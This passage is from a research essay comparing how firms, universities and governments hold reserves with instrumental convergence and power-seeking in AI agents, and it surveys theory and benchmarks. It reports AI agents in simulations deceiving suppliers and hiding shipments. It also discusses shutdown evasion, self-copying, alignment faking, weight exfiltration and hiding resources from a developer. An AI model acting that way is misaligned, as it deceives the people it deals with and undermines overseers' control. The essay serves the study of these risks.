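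A better reason is protection against a fall in income. A university can't sell shares in itself, its buildings make poor collateral, and it can't easily dismiss professors with tenure. The precautionary models predict a large reserve under these conditions. Hansmann calculated that Yale could have replaced all its federal funding from its endowment for twenty years. But when Yale ran into financial trouble in the 1970s, its withdrawals net of new gifts fell, averaging 2.2% of the endowment a year from 1971 to 1980, compared with 3.4% from 1967 to 1970. This is only weak evidence against the buffer explanation, because share prices had fallen, which made it a bad time to sell.

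An endowment can also protect a university's independence. Harvard received 55% of its income from the Massachusetts legislature between 1700 and 1800, and politicians sometimes cut its funding when it resisted their views. After losing public support in the early nineteenth century, both Harvard and Yale built up endowments. But when federal money became important after the Second World War, Yale's endowment shrank relative to its budget, whereas a university that saved mainly to stay independent of the government would have increased its endowment relative to its budget.

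A large fund can also attract political pressure. *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) describes proposals to raise the American tax on some university endowments from 1.4% to 21%. Hansmann gives older examples from Tang dynasty China and sixteenth-century England, where the state confiscated monasteries' wealth partly because it seemed excessive for the services they provided.

Donors often prefer gifts that last forever, which explains part of the accumulation. But in 1985, about a third of the average university's endowment was money it was free to spend. Private foundations are an even clearer case, because most preserve their capital even though few of their founders required it and most will never receive another large gift.

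Hansmann suggests that trustees may care about the endowment itself. Many come from business and find it easier to judge an investment portfolio than a philosophy department. He concludes that universities often treat an endowment as "an objective in its own right".

### Cutting staff to protect the fund

Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) tested this in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* by looking at what universities did after their investments gained or lost value. Their working paper covers about 200 American universities that award doctorates, with payout data from 1993 to 2009.

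Most of these universities pay out a fixed percentage of their endowment's average value over several years. Suppose the rule is 5% of a three-year average, and the fund was worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million at the start of each of the last three years. The university should pay out $4.5 million this year, even if the fund loses $20 million during the year. The loss should reduce payouts only gradually, as it enters the average.

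Brown and colleagues had the exact payout rules of 69 universities. After a loss equal to 10% of a university's yearly budget, the universities paid out about half a percentage point less of the fund than their rules required. In the example, if $20 million were 10% of the university's budget, it would pay out about $4 million instead of $4.5 million. After gains, payouts did not clearly differ from what the rules required.

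Compared with similar universities, those that suffered a loss of this size had 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track professors by the end of the year, and the number fell by a further 6.1% the next year. They also had 6.5% fewer support staff, but no fewer administrators.

Legal limits don't seem to explain the cuts. For much of the period, the law restricted spending from gifts that had fallen below their original value, but allowing for this barely changed the results.

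These universities seem to treat the reserve as an end in itself, since they cut the work it was supposed to protect. The strongest evidence is that they cut payouts after losses only when the endowment was within 10% of its value on the day the president took office. That starting value doesn't affect how many professors the university needs, but it is a convenient measure of the president's success. A large endowment can bring a president prestige, better jobs and higher pay. So even if the university appears to value the fund for its own sake, the president may want it as a means to those rewards.

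Universities may have good reason to cut early. A university that has lost a fifth of its endowment may be permanently poorer, and small cuts now could prevent larger ones later. Money left in the fund can also buy assets while they are cheap. Institutional Investor's *Are Endowments Contrarians?* reported research finding that endowments tend to invest after crises and sell risky assets before downturns. The law may also make endowments less useful as a buffer. *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (2015) presents a model in which a 7% limit on yearly payouts harms the universities that value their own projects.

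These arguments could justify caution after a loss, but they don't explain why the president's starting point should matter. However, endowments were that close to the starting point in only 12% of the observations. In the rest, Brown and colleagues found no significant link between losses and payout rates. In bad years, most universities, most of the time, apparently neither hoarded their reserves nor drew on them more than usual.

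### Governments that insure against a sudden stop

Governments hold reserves of foreign currency that they can use in a "sudden stop", when foreign lenders suddenly refuse to renew their country's loans. *The Optimal Level of International Reserves for Emerging Market Countries* (Jeanne and Rancière, 2011) models reserves as insurance against sudden stops.

As a simplified example of how the insurance works, suppose a country produces 100 a year and owes foreigners 10 in short-term loans. Each year it has a 10% chance of a sudden stop, in which it must repay the loans and its output falls by 6. Without insurance, it would then have 84 left to spend. Each unit of cover costs 0.115 a year, of which 0.10 is the fair price for a 10% risk and 0.015 is the extra cost of keeping money in liquid assets.

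If the country bought 16 units of cover, it could spend about 98 whether or not a crisis came, but the extra cost makes a smaller amount better. Under a common assumption about how much people dislike risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), the best amount is about 8.5, which lets the country spend 99 in a normal year and about 91.5 in a crisis. A popular rule of thumb, which Jeanne (2007) compared with a model of this kind, is to hold enough to cover all short-term debt, or 10 in this example.

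Jeanne and Rancière found that plausible assumptions could explain reserves roughly as large as those many emerging market countries hold. Mihailov and Nasir (2022), in *Sudden Stops, Productivity and the Optimal Level of International Reserves*, added production and growth to the model and put the optimal level of reserves for a typical emerging economy at 7.5% of annual output.

The build-up of reserves in Asia's emerging economies is harder to explain. Jeanne and Rancière could account for it only by assuming both that a crisis would be very costly and that the countries were very averse to risk. In the example, doubling the fall in output to 12 raises the best reserve to about 15, and raising risk aversion from 2 to 5 as well brings it to about 19. *Optimal Holdings of International Reserves* used a different model and did not adjust it to fit actual holdings. Just before the 2008 crisis,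 Asian reserves were above the model's optimal level, Latin American reserves were close to it and Eastern European reserves were below it.

Governments can also buy foreign currency to help their exporters. In Matsumoto's model, these purchases keep the country's own currency cheap, which helps exporters become more productive. China, Malaysia and Thailand added reserves worth 3.5% to 5% of output a year on average, while many Latin American countries added less than 1%. If helping exporters was the main motive in Asia, the large reserves were partly a by-product of export policy, much as American firms' foreign cash was a by-product of avoiding tax.

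Countries may also hold more reserves because they compare themselves with their neighbours. The IMF warned in 2011 that when countries judge their needs by what their peers hold, their estimates of those needs probably rise as actual holdings rise.

Political conflict can reduce reserves. Aizenman and Marion (2004) found that governments want smaller reserves where there is more corruption or where future policymakers are more likely to act opportunistically. A government has less reason to save if it expects its successors to waste the money.

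### Comparing the four kinds of organisation

| Organisation | Stated goal | Reserve | What predicts its size | Who can demand it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed firm | Profit for owners | Cash | Risky income, costly outside finance, managers' interests | Shareholders, with difficulty |
| Charity | A service or cause | Savings and endowment | State oversight, donors' conditions | Nobody, though donors can restrict gifts |
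| University | Teaching and research | Endowment | Past gifts, investment returns, payout rules | Nobody, though governments can tax it |
| Government | Public welfare | Foreign currency | Risk of a sudden stop, export policy, corruption | Later governments can spend it |

These cases suggest some convergence across goals. Organisations with very different aims all keep reserves, partly to get through shortages. The evidence from charities and governments also suggests that a reserve helps an agent only if the agent, or someone with similar aims, will control it later, a condition that statements of the thesis often leave out. People save less when they expect others to misuse the money.

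But people run all of these organisations, and people tend to want status and secure jobs whatever their employer's goals. University trustees often bring habits from business, and newer universities may copy older ones. Similar reserves could therefore come from similar managers rather than from anything that goal-directed agents share.

Laws and financial systems also affect how much organisations save. Hansmann notes that private universities in Japan generally relied on debt, although they had much the same goal as American ones. Until 1985, endowed institutions in Germany had to spend nearly all their income each year. Canada has required charities to spend most of their donations promptly. Even within the United States, most colleges have little or no endowment and spend essentially all their income every year, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Endowment for a Rainy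 Day*. These colleges may want reserves they can't afford, but the goal of educating students doesn't produce a large fund by itself.

The monasteries grew rich in very different societies, which is some evidence that accumulation doesn't depend on modern finance or American law. But they were still human institutions, and historians are more likely to remember the rich ones.

All the goals in the table are also open-ended. A university can always do more research, and a government can always make its people better off, so more money is always useful. None of these cases involves an agent with a limited goal, such as a charity that exists only to build one bridge. Once the bridge was safely finished, the charity would no longer need a reserve, but its staff might still want to keep one.

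## What carries over from firms to AI agents

People run all the organisations described so far, and none of them has a goal it could finish. An AI agent may differ in both respects. Nobody can survey the goals of agents that don't exist yet, so some researchers have asked what an agent would do under most possible goals.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and it has inspired several others. Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. A discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent cares about the future. At zero, only the next state matters, and close to one, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. The agent always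 makes the choices that bring it the most reward.

Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The first shuts it down for good. The second lets it into a corridor, from which it can go to state A or state B and stay there for ever. Each possible goal gives shutdown, A and B rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in a different order, and a patient agent will choose the outcome worth 3. Shutdown is worth 3 in two of the six possible orders, so the agent presses the second button in the other four. Even if we don't know the agent's goal, we know that two-thirds of these goals favour staying on. If the corridor led to 99 such states, shutdown would be best for only 1% of goals.

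Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there can do, averaged over many goals:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

V is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, and R is the reward of the state itself. The formula subtracts R because the agent can't change its current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If every reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

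The theorem extends this counting to much larger worlds. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open to it after another, made up of different states arranged in the same pattern. Then the first action gives the agent at least as much power under most goals. It is also at least as likely to be the best choice, provided the agent can't reach the same states in some other way. "Most" means that if we rearrange any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the first action as the second. Since shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single future, most goals favour avoiding it.

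The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always chooses perfectly, and that its goal depends only on which states it visits and when. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the assumption of perfect choice. It covers many decision-making methods that someone could direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function.

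Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with long horizons will accumulate resources, to the detriment of any others around them. The theorem doesn't show this, and Thorstad notes that they offer little argument for it. Cash resembles the corridor because it can become many things, while a warehouse is more like one of the states where an agent might end up. But holding cash costs a firm money, whereas entering the corridor doesn't lower the agent's reward. Suppose that it did, that rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, and that the reduction is 0.17 in whichever state the agent then chooses. Only half of all goals would favour the corridor, and with any larger reduction most would favour shutdown. With 99 states to choose from, the reduction would have to be 0.49 to have the same effect. So, as with firms, we still have to ask whether flexibility is worth what the agent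 gives up for it.

### From possible goals to actual agents

A tendency that holds for most possible goals may be a poor guide to the agents people actually build. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but doesn't try to earn it, because the money isn't worth the time and the attempt might fail. To find out what most agents would rationally pursue, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but finds no similar bias towards acquiring resources.

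Gallow accepts that gaining resources and gaining choices can overlap in particular decisions, but denies that they are the same thing. The overlap is probably large for cash, since firms hold it mainly because they can exchange it for other things. Gallow's result therefore seems to count less against the claim that agents accumulate flexible resources than against the same claim about resources in general.

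Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it supports the claim that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. As Turner and colleagues define power, an agent gains it whenever it gets into a better position to achieve its goals, which could include helping people or saving whales.

Thorstad also shows that the counting depends on how we describe the options. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where an agent can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so we could make agents safe just by telling them about it. This seems absurd, probably because a sensible agent would value all of Dreamland about as much as being shut down. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. Money raises the same problem,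 since we could describe a bank balance as one state or as thousands, one for every account that might hold it.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on swapped versions of it. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the things he could have done, most of the swapped versions favour a crime, yet he is no more dangerous. The objection is strong if training shapes an agent's goals reasonably well, but if training leaves them close to random, the number of swapped versions that favour an action becomes informative.

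Tarsney defends more of the thesis. If a resource such as money or computing power widens, in every direction, the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, then any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want it and will accept a small enough risk to get it. Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another.

Tarsney's proof of this limit works for three or more possible outcomes. Suppose there are four. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. The table shows the chance of a good result for two agents that make the best use of each option.

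| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good, one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good, three are bad | 33% | 50% |

Which option gives more power depends on the agent's goal. A cash reserve is more like the first option, because it mainly protects a firm against its worst outcomes. A firm that needs one spectacular success might do better to spend all its money on a single project.

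The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes everything the two options offer, so an agent of either kind would want it. Tarsney expects most agents to find it tempting unless they would have to give up too much to get it or their prospects are already very good. But he expects the thesis to predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

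### Seven questions about an AI agent

The evidence from firms suggests questions to ask about a particular AI agent. The answers below are inferences from that evidence and from the theory, since none of the studies included an AI agent.

Firms that could borrow easily held much less cash, and in a perfect capital market firms would need none. Similarly, an AI agent has little reason to store computing power if its developer supplies more whenever a task requires it. We can be fairly confident that this carries over, because the reasoning only compares how easy a resource is to get now with how easy it will be to get later. But the agent's access has to be reliable, just as a credit line has to be reliable before it can replace a firm's cash.

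How reliably an agent can get resources also depends on what it wants them for. A developer will approve requests that serve the developer's purposes, so an agent with a different goal can't count on getting resources to pursue that goal. Such an agent is in the position of a financially constrained firm. Like the managers Jensen described, it would also gain from holding resources that it can use without anyone's approval.

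An agent needs a reserve only if it might run short. Firms in the model by Chen and colleagues held no cash if they could predict each period's income. Likewise, an agent with one task and an ample budget has little reason to save, but one that runs a business for years does. Uncertainty should lead agents to save more, as it does firms in the model, but the size of the effect is hard to guess. A more capable agent may forecast its needs better and save less, or it may take on longer and riskier projects and save more.

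Some resources are easier to keep than others. An hour of computing time that nobody uses is gone, so an agent can't build up a stock of hours, although it can keep money to buy them later. Passwords, permissions and copies of its own software take almost no effort to keep, so an agent is more likely to accumulate access than idle computers. Like firms, AI agents should accumulate more when resources are easier to keep, but estimates of firms' holding costs don't apply to them. As Gallow points out, a cost is something the agent doesn't want, and we can't assume that an AI agent minds the same things as a firm. Developers can also discourage accumulation by shutting down agents that store things they have no use for.

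A short horizon reduces accumulation, and this condition carries over most reliably from firms to AI agents. In the example with two buttons, an agent that cared only about the next state would be equally likely to press either. The firm with 100 to spare would pay out everything if it were closing this year. But an agent's goal can outlast the agent, so one whose developer deletes it after each task might still leave resources to a successor with the same goal. A short horizon also limits accumulation less if the agent works very fast, since it could acquire a great deal in a year.

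We have only theory about agents whose goals can be fully met. Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it would be irrational. Bostrom's paperclip maker wants only 32 paperclips but might never stop, because it would lose nothing by acquiring more resources. A limited goal therefore reduces accumulation, but perhaps only when the agent also loses something by continuing.

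The sixth question is who can take the surplus back. The manager who owned 5% of her firm kept cash that the owners wanted, because she bore so little of the loss. An AI agent owns none of the firm it works for, so unless its goal includes the owners' interests, it bears none of their losses and has more reason to keep resources. But a developer can cancel an agent's budget far more easily than shareholders can replace a board. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger. The threat of losing resources can also backfire. Some of the firms that won lawsuits seem to have spent the money quickly so that nobody would buy the company to get it. An agent that expects to lose its budget might similarly turn it into something harder to recover.

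Rivals can lead each other to hold larger reserves, as in a price war, but they also prevent each other from gaining absolute power. How far this applies to AI agents depends on whether they would compete at all. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings and none is worse off. Copies of an AI agent with the same goal could similarly share one reserve, which rival firms can't do.

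### Do corporations disprove the case for AI catastrophe?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) applies a common argument for expecting AI to cause a catastrophe to corporations instead. In this version, competition favours corporations that pursue goals effectively, but their goals differ from humanity's, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. Corporations can also do far more than any individual, so the argument implies that they will gradually take control of the future. Corporations do seek power, but people and governments have been able to manage the problems they cause, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

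Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough to be dangerous. If so, the argument about AI has to include these conditions and show that AI systems won't meet them. She also doubts that many goals make it worthwhile to take over the world. Doing so would help her find romance, for example, but would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. AI systems might need less effort, but she considers it an open empirical question whether they would need little enough. This is the same question as the one about a target level, on a much larger scale.

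Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that companies differ greatly from superintelligent AI. Companies sometimes act as if they want to survive, and sometimes as if their executives are lazy. Employees will do only so much to save their company, and would object to being used as raw material. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution. If a company gained by assassinating a rival's chief executive, the people who took the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit.

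Arbital also argues that companies are often no cleverer than their cleverest employees. Thousands of engineers can design a better aircraft than one engineer, but a company playing the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than its best player. Companies can't think faster than people, and they face other companies, governments and trading partners of similar ability. A superintelligent AI system might improve its own algorithms, think much faster than people and cooperate perfectly with its copies. With a large enough lead, it would have no equals to restrain it.

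These positions are closer than they look, because Grace asks for the missing conditions and Arbital lists them. The remaining dispute is whether AI systems will differ from companies enough, and soon enough, to escape the restraints that work on companies. Arbital warns against treating superintelligent systems as harmless just because companies are.

Incoherence and human weakness don't seem to be what limits companies' cash balances. This bears on one part of the dispute, because if they were the only limits, a coherent machine might not stop accumulating. The firm in the model by Bolton and colleagues is perfectly coherent and has no employees, but it still stops at a limit because holding cash is costly and its owners can use the money elsewhere. The people inside real firms often seem to make them hold more cash than that reasoning supports.

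This doesn't show that an AI agent would stop too. The model limits cash relative to the firm's size, and the firm can keep growing. The model also assumes that the firm can't escape its costs or its owners, whereas the concern on Arbital is that a superintelligent system could. We can't learn how an agent without equals would behave from any amount of data about firms that have them.

Governments may be a better comparison than companies because they are the most powerful human organisations, and their record is less reassuring. Governments have built nuclear arsenals that could kill much of humanity, and some have seized enormous power over their own people with disastrous results. Companies stay manageable partly because governments constrain them. No large state would let a company keep nuclear weapons, for example. Companies are therefore poor evidence of how an organisation behaves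 when it has no higher authority above it.

But even the most powerful governments have never ruled the whole world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about people in other countries. An AI system might similarly want some power but not enough to seek human extinction. We can't tell from the history of states whether they held back because they cared, because others stopped them or because conquest would have taken too many resources. Their foreign currency reserves don't help us tell, since governments hold them mainly to deal with markets and lenders, while their power over rivals comes from armies and industry.

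### Using the need for resources to control AI agents

If AI agents need resources, people could influence them by threatening to take those resources away. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal system that would do this. They note that people usually see instrumental convergence as a source of danger, but argue that agents' need for resources can also give the law leverage over them.

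Their proposal begins with the difficulty of deciding which agent to punish. An AI assistant might make seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, consult other companies' models and delete most of the copies afterwards. If one copy breaks into a neighbour's network, it may be deleted before anyone can punish it. Even if it still exists, a penalty that falls on a different agent won't deter it.

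Arbel and colleagues therefore propose "algorithmic corporations", or A-corps, which people would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The agent in charge would hold a secure digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to $100. Every action using the key or a permission would legally count as the A-corp's own, so victims could always trace it to the A-corp and its human owners.

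If the A-corp caused harm, a court could confiscate its property. The agents in charge would then have less money and computing power for whatever they were trying to do. Arbel and colleagues argue that this gives the agents a reason to obey the law even if they don't care about it or aren't conscious. It also gives them a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Agents that chose badly would run out of money, so competition would favour well-run A-corps, much as Alchian thought it favoured profitable firms.

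The scheme would also make escape less attractive. An agent might secretly copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to a computer outside its developer's control. But the copy would need money for computing power, and sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

The threat works only if the agent has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp could gain 10 from a fraud, with a 20% chance that a court would find out and take everything it owned. If it owned 100, the fraud would cost it 20 on average, so a rational agent wouldn't commit it. If it owned 30, the average cost would be only 6, and the fraud would pay. The A-corp has to own more than 50 before the threat deters it.

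So the law would have to let AI agents accumulate resources, or even require them to, so that there is something to take away. That conflicts with the aim of keeping those resources small. Shareholders face a milder version of this problem, since the cash that protects a firm in a bad year also gives its managers more to misuse. A possible compromise is to make each A-corp leave a deposit that a court could seize but the agents couldn't spend.

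The conditions that reduce accumulation would also weaken the leverage. An agent with a short horizon or a nearly finished goal will soon have little use for its property, so the threat of losing it is weak. An agent that could steal computing power wouldn't depend on lawful sellers. Arbel and colleagues list among the objections that an agent could switch identities to avoid punishment, or do catastrophic harm in a single act. Confiscation comes after the harm, so it can't deter an agent that expects its act to put it beyond any court's reach.

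## Tests of resource accumulation in AI agents

Researchers can run an AI agent through the same simulated year many times under different rules, which they cannot do with a firm. They could therefore test directly whether AI agents accumulate resources, instead of inferring it from how companies behave.

A fair test has to meet three requirements. The resource can't be the agent's score, because an agent that accumulates money after we tell it to maximise money has only done what we asked. The agent has to give something up to hold the resource. The experimenter also has to vary how easily the agent can get more, because the cost-based version of instrumental convergence predicts reserves only where refills are difficult or uncertain. No published experiment appears to meet all three, though several are still informative.

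### What models write about shutdown, copying and deception

Some researchers test for instrumental convergence by reading what language models write when given the chance to misbehave. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, has 76 tasks in six categories, which let a model try to evade shutdown, hack computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to be aligned or deceive people.

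*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on these tasks. OLMo-3-7B-Think is an open language model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed convergent behaviour, and a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the same responses as a check. The table shows results for four of the 16 copies.

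| Stage of training | Convergent responses | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, final copy | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The rate peaked early and then fell below where it started, which is evidence against the idea that training a model to pursue a reward always makes it seek power. In a larger model from the same family, the rate also fell, from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end.

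The fall is more certain than the early rise. Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the further increase to the peak was only six tasks. At the peak, the two judges agreed only about half the time, compared with an average of 68.75% across all 16 copies. However, the fall could be a result of the limit on response length. Alparslan and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so if the model's reasoning grew longer during training, more responses would have ended before the model proposed any action.

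Alparslan and colleagues suggest that getting a maths or coding answer right gives a model little reason to acquire resources. This fits the evidence from firms, since a model that answers one question and stops has no later use for resources it saves. But none of the six kinds of task measures how much of a resource a model keeps, so the study can't show whether models accumulate resources.

### Agents that run businesses

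Business simulations give agents a resource to manage. In *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in commerce, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, second only to GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*.

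Under the instructions, only the agent's bank balance counts. A large balance therefore shows that the agent is good at its assigned goal, and even $63,000 would not be evidence of instrumental convergence. To make money, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. So agents with money as their goal will sometimes pursue it at other people's expense, at least in a simulation.

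Backlund and Petersson, who created the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), said it also tests whether models can acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. This tests the models' ability rather than their motive.

Unlike its successor, the original version had the advantage of including unsold stock in its score, at wholesale price. Agents in *AutoVend* (2026), a 180-day simulation, are similarly told to maximise net assets. Buying stock doesn't change an agent's score at first, so how it divides its assets between cash and stock could show how much it values flexibility.

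Agents often fail to keep enough cash to survive. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models each run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each model did this three times, starting with $1 million each time. The score was the cash left at the end, and the company closed if its cash fell below zero. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. In its best run, GPT-5.5 built up $6.6 million but finished with $33,000.

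Other models were more careful with their cash. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less and wait, while Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first and became more passive once it had a cash cushion. Opus 4.8 may resemble a firm that has reached its target cash level, but the simulated company had no owners to pay, so the agent could only spend extra cash or keep it. We therefore can't tell where an agent would stop saving if it had no other good use for the money.

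*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives agents a better reason to hold a reserve. They pay their costs immediately but receive their sales revenue days later, and they go bankrupt if their bank balance stays negative for ten days. However, the benchmark also instructs them to manage their working capital carefully, so an agent that kept a buffer would again be following instructions.

In the newest of these tests, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), three models each started five real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models had $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, partly because it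 advertised heavily.

Astra still had about 91% of its money at the end. According to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. An agent that sees no project worth its cost should leave its money alone, as should a firm, so the unspent money is not evidence of hoarding. It could hardly have been a reserve either, because the test ended after 77 hours and left nothing to save for.

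Older agents often had the opposite problem. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents running real businesses had made a meaningful profit, and they regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money. Futurism described an agent that ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices and ruined itself by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These agents were less capable than current ones, but they show that an agent may fail to protect a resource it needs.

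### Buffers in payments and household saving

In *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked a ChatGPT reasoning model to manage a bank's money during the day in a system for large payments. Holding money back protects the bank against a sudden shortage but delays the payments it owes. Without any special training, the model kept precautionary buffers and set priorities much as a prudent cash manager would.

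This meets two of the requirements for a fair test, because the goal was not simply to end up with more money, and holding money had a cost. But keeping a buffer is a normal part of a cash manager's job, and the model's training data probably included descriptions of how people do it. The result is good evidence that a model can identify when a reserve is useful, but much weaker evidence that it would build one while pursuing another goal.

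An agent may also build a reserve but fail to use it when needed. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) simulated people who followed a language model's advice on saving over their lives. The advice implied unusual patience and relied on simple rules. When a person lost their job and their income fell by about half, the advice was to cut spending by a similar proportion. In the standard economic model, spending barely falls because the person draws on savings.

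The language model's advice resembles the behaviour of the universities that cut staff to protect their endowments, but the cause may be different. Real people also cut their spending when they lose their jobs, so the model may have learned to recommend what people usually do. It was advising on other people's money and gained nothing if they saved it.

### Simulated societies

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built a small economy in which five agents, each running a different small language model, needed energy to stay active. They used energy whenever they generated text and earned it by answering exam questions correctly. An agent that reached zero shut down until another agent gave it some energy. In some runs, each agent's instructions were to maximise its own energy, and in others to maximise the group's total energy. There were five runs for each goal,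 each lasting up to 30 rounds.

With the selfish goal, the agents never gave any energy away. With the group goal, gifts made up 29% of one agent's actions and between 3% and 13% of three others'. Almost all the gifts went to the two largest models, which used energy fastest. When Hansen and colleagues made text use the same small amount of energy for every model, no agent ran out of energy or gave any away under either goal.

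The agents with the selfish goal were only following instructions when they kept their energy. The group goal is more informative because a gift doesn't directly change the group's total. Agents with this goal gave mostly to revive others, so they seem to have been responding to shortages. But they judged the effects of these gifts poorly. The two largest models earned less than half of the energy they spent, so reviving them probably reduced the group's total. The most generous agent also shut down in 40% of runs, compared with none under the selfish goal.

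Hansen and colleagues also halved the number of available questions, which comes close to varying how easily agents can get more energy. Some agents then used less energy per round and were idle more often, as we might expect if they were saving. But the changes were small and differed between agents, and having fewer questions to consider may simply have made decisions quicker.

We should be careful about drawing conclusions from societies like this one. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared AI agents with people in several classic experiments, including the public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. In the first round, eight of 11 models gave about as much as people do. People usually keep more for themselves as the game goes on, but the models did not,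 so their behaviour after the first round is a poor guide to what people would do.

Agents can still rush to protect themselves when they share a financial system. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) placed several agents in simulated markets and found that they repeatedly caused collective failures by making decisions that protected each of them individually, although nobody had told them to destabilise anything. The paper compares this with the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day. This suggests that AI agents may value a resource more when others could take it first, as firms did when they drew on their credit lines in 2008.

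### An experiment modelled on the firm studies

A fairer test, which nobody appears to have run, could be based on the example of the firm with 100 to spare. Suppose an agent's only goal is to translate as many pages as possible. It starts with 100 credits, each of which pays for one page. It can use them now or keep them for the next round, but each credit it keeps takes 0.02 pages off its final count. In the next round, it receives an allowance that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 120 credits, and an urgent job that uses 60 credits and counts as 80 pages. If it doesn't have enough credits, it can buy more for 1.25 pages each, a surcharge of 25%. At the end, any remaining credits pay for ordinary pages.

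The agent's best reserve follows from the same comparison as the firm's. The chance that it will need the kth credit is (60 − k)/120, and the credit is worth keeping if:

(60 − k)/120 × surcharge > 0.02

With a surcharge of 25%, this gives about 50. The experimenter can then change one condition at a time.

| Change | Best reserve |
|---|---|
| None | About 50 |
| Surcharge of 10% | 36 |
| Surcharge of 5% | 12 |
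| No surcharge | 0 |
| Allowance certain to be 60 | 0 |
| Urgent job comes only when the allowance is above 60 | 0 |
| Urgent job comes only when the allowance is below 60 | About 50 |
| Agent starts with 300 credits | About 50 |

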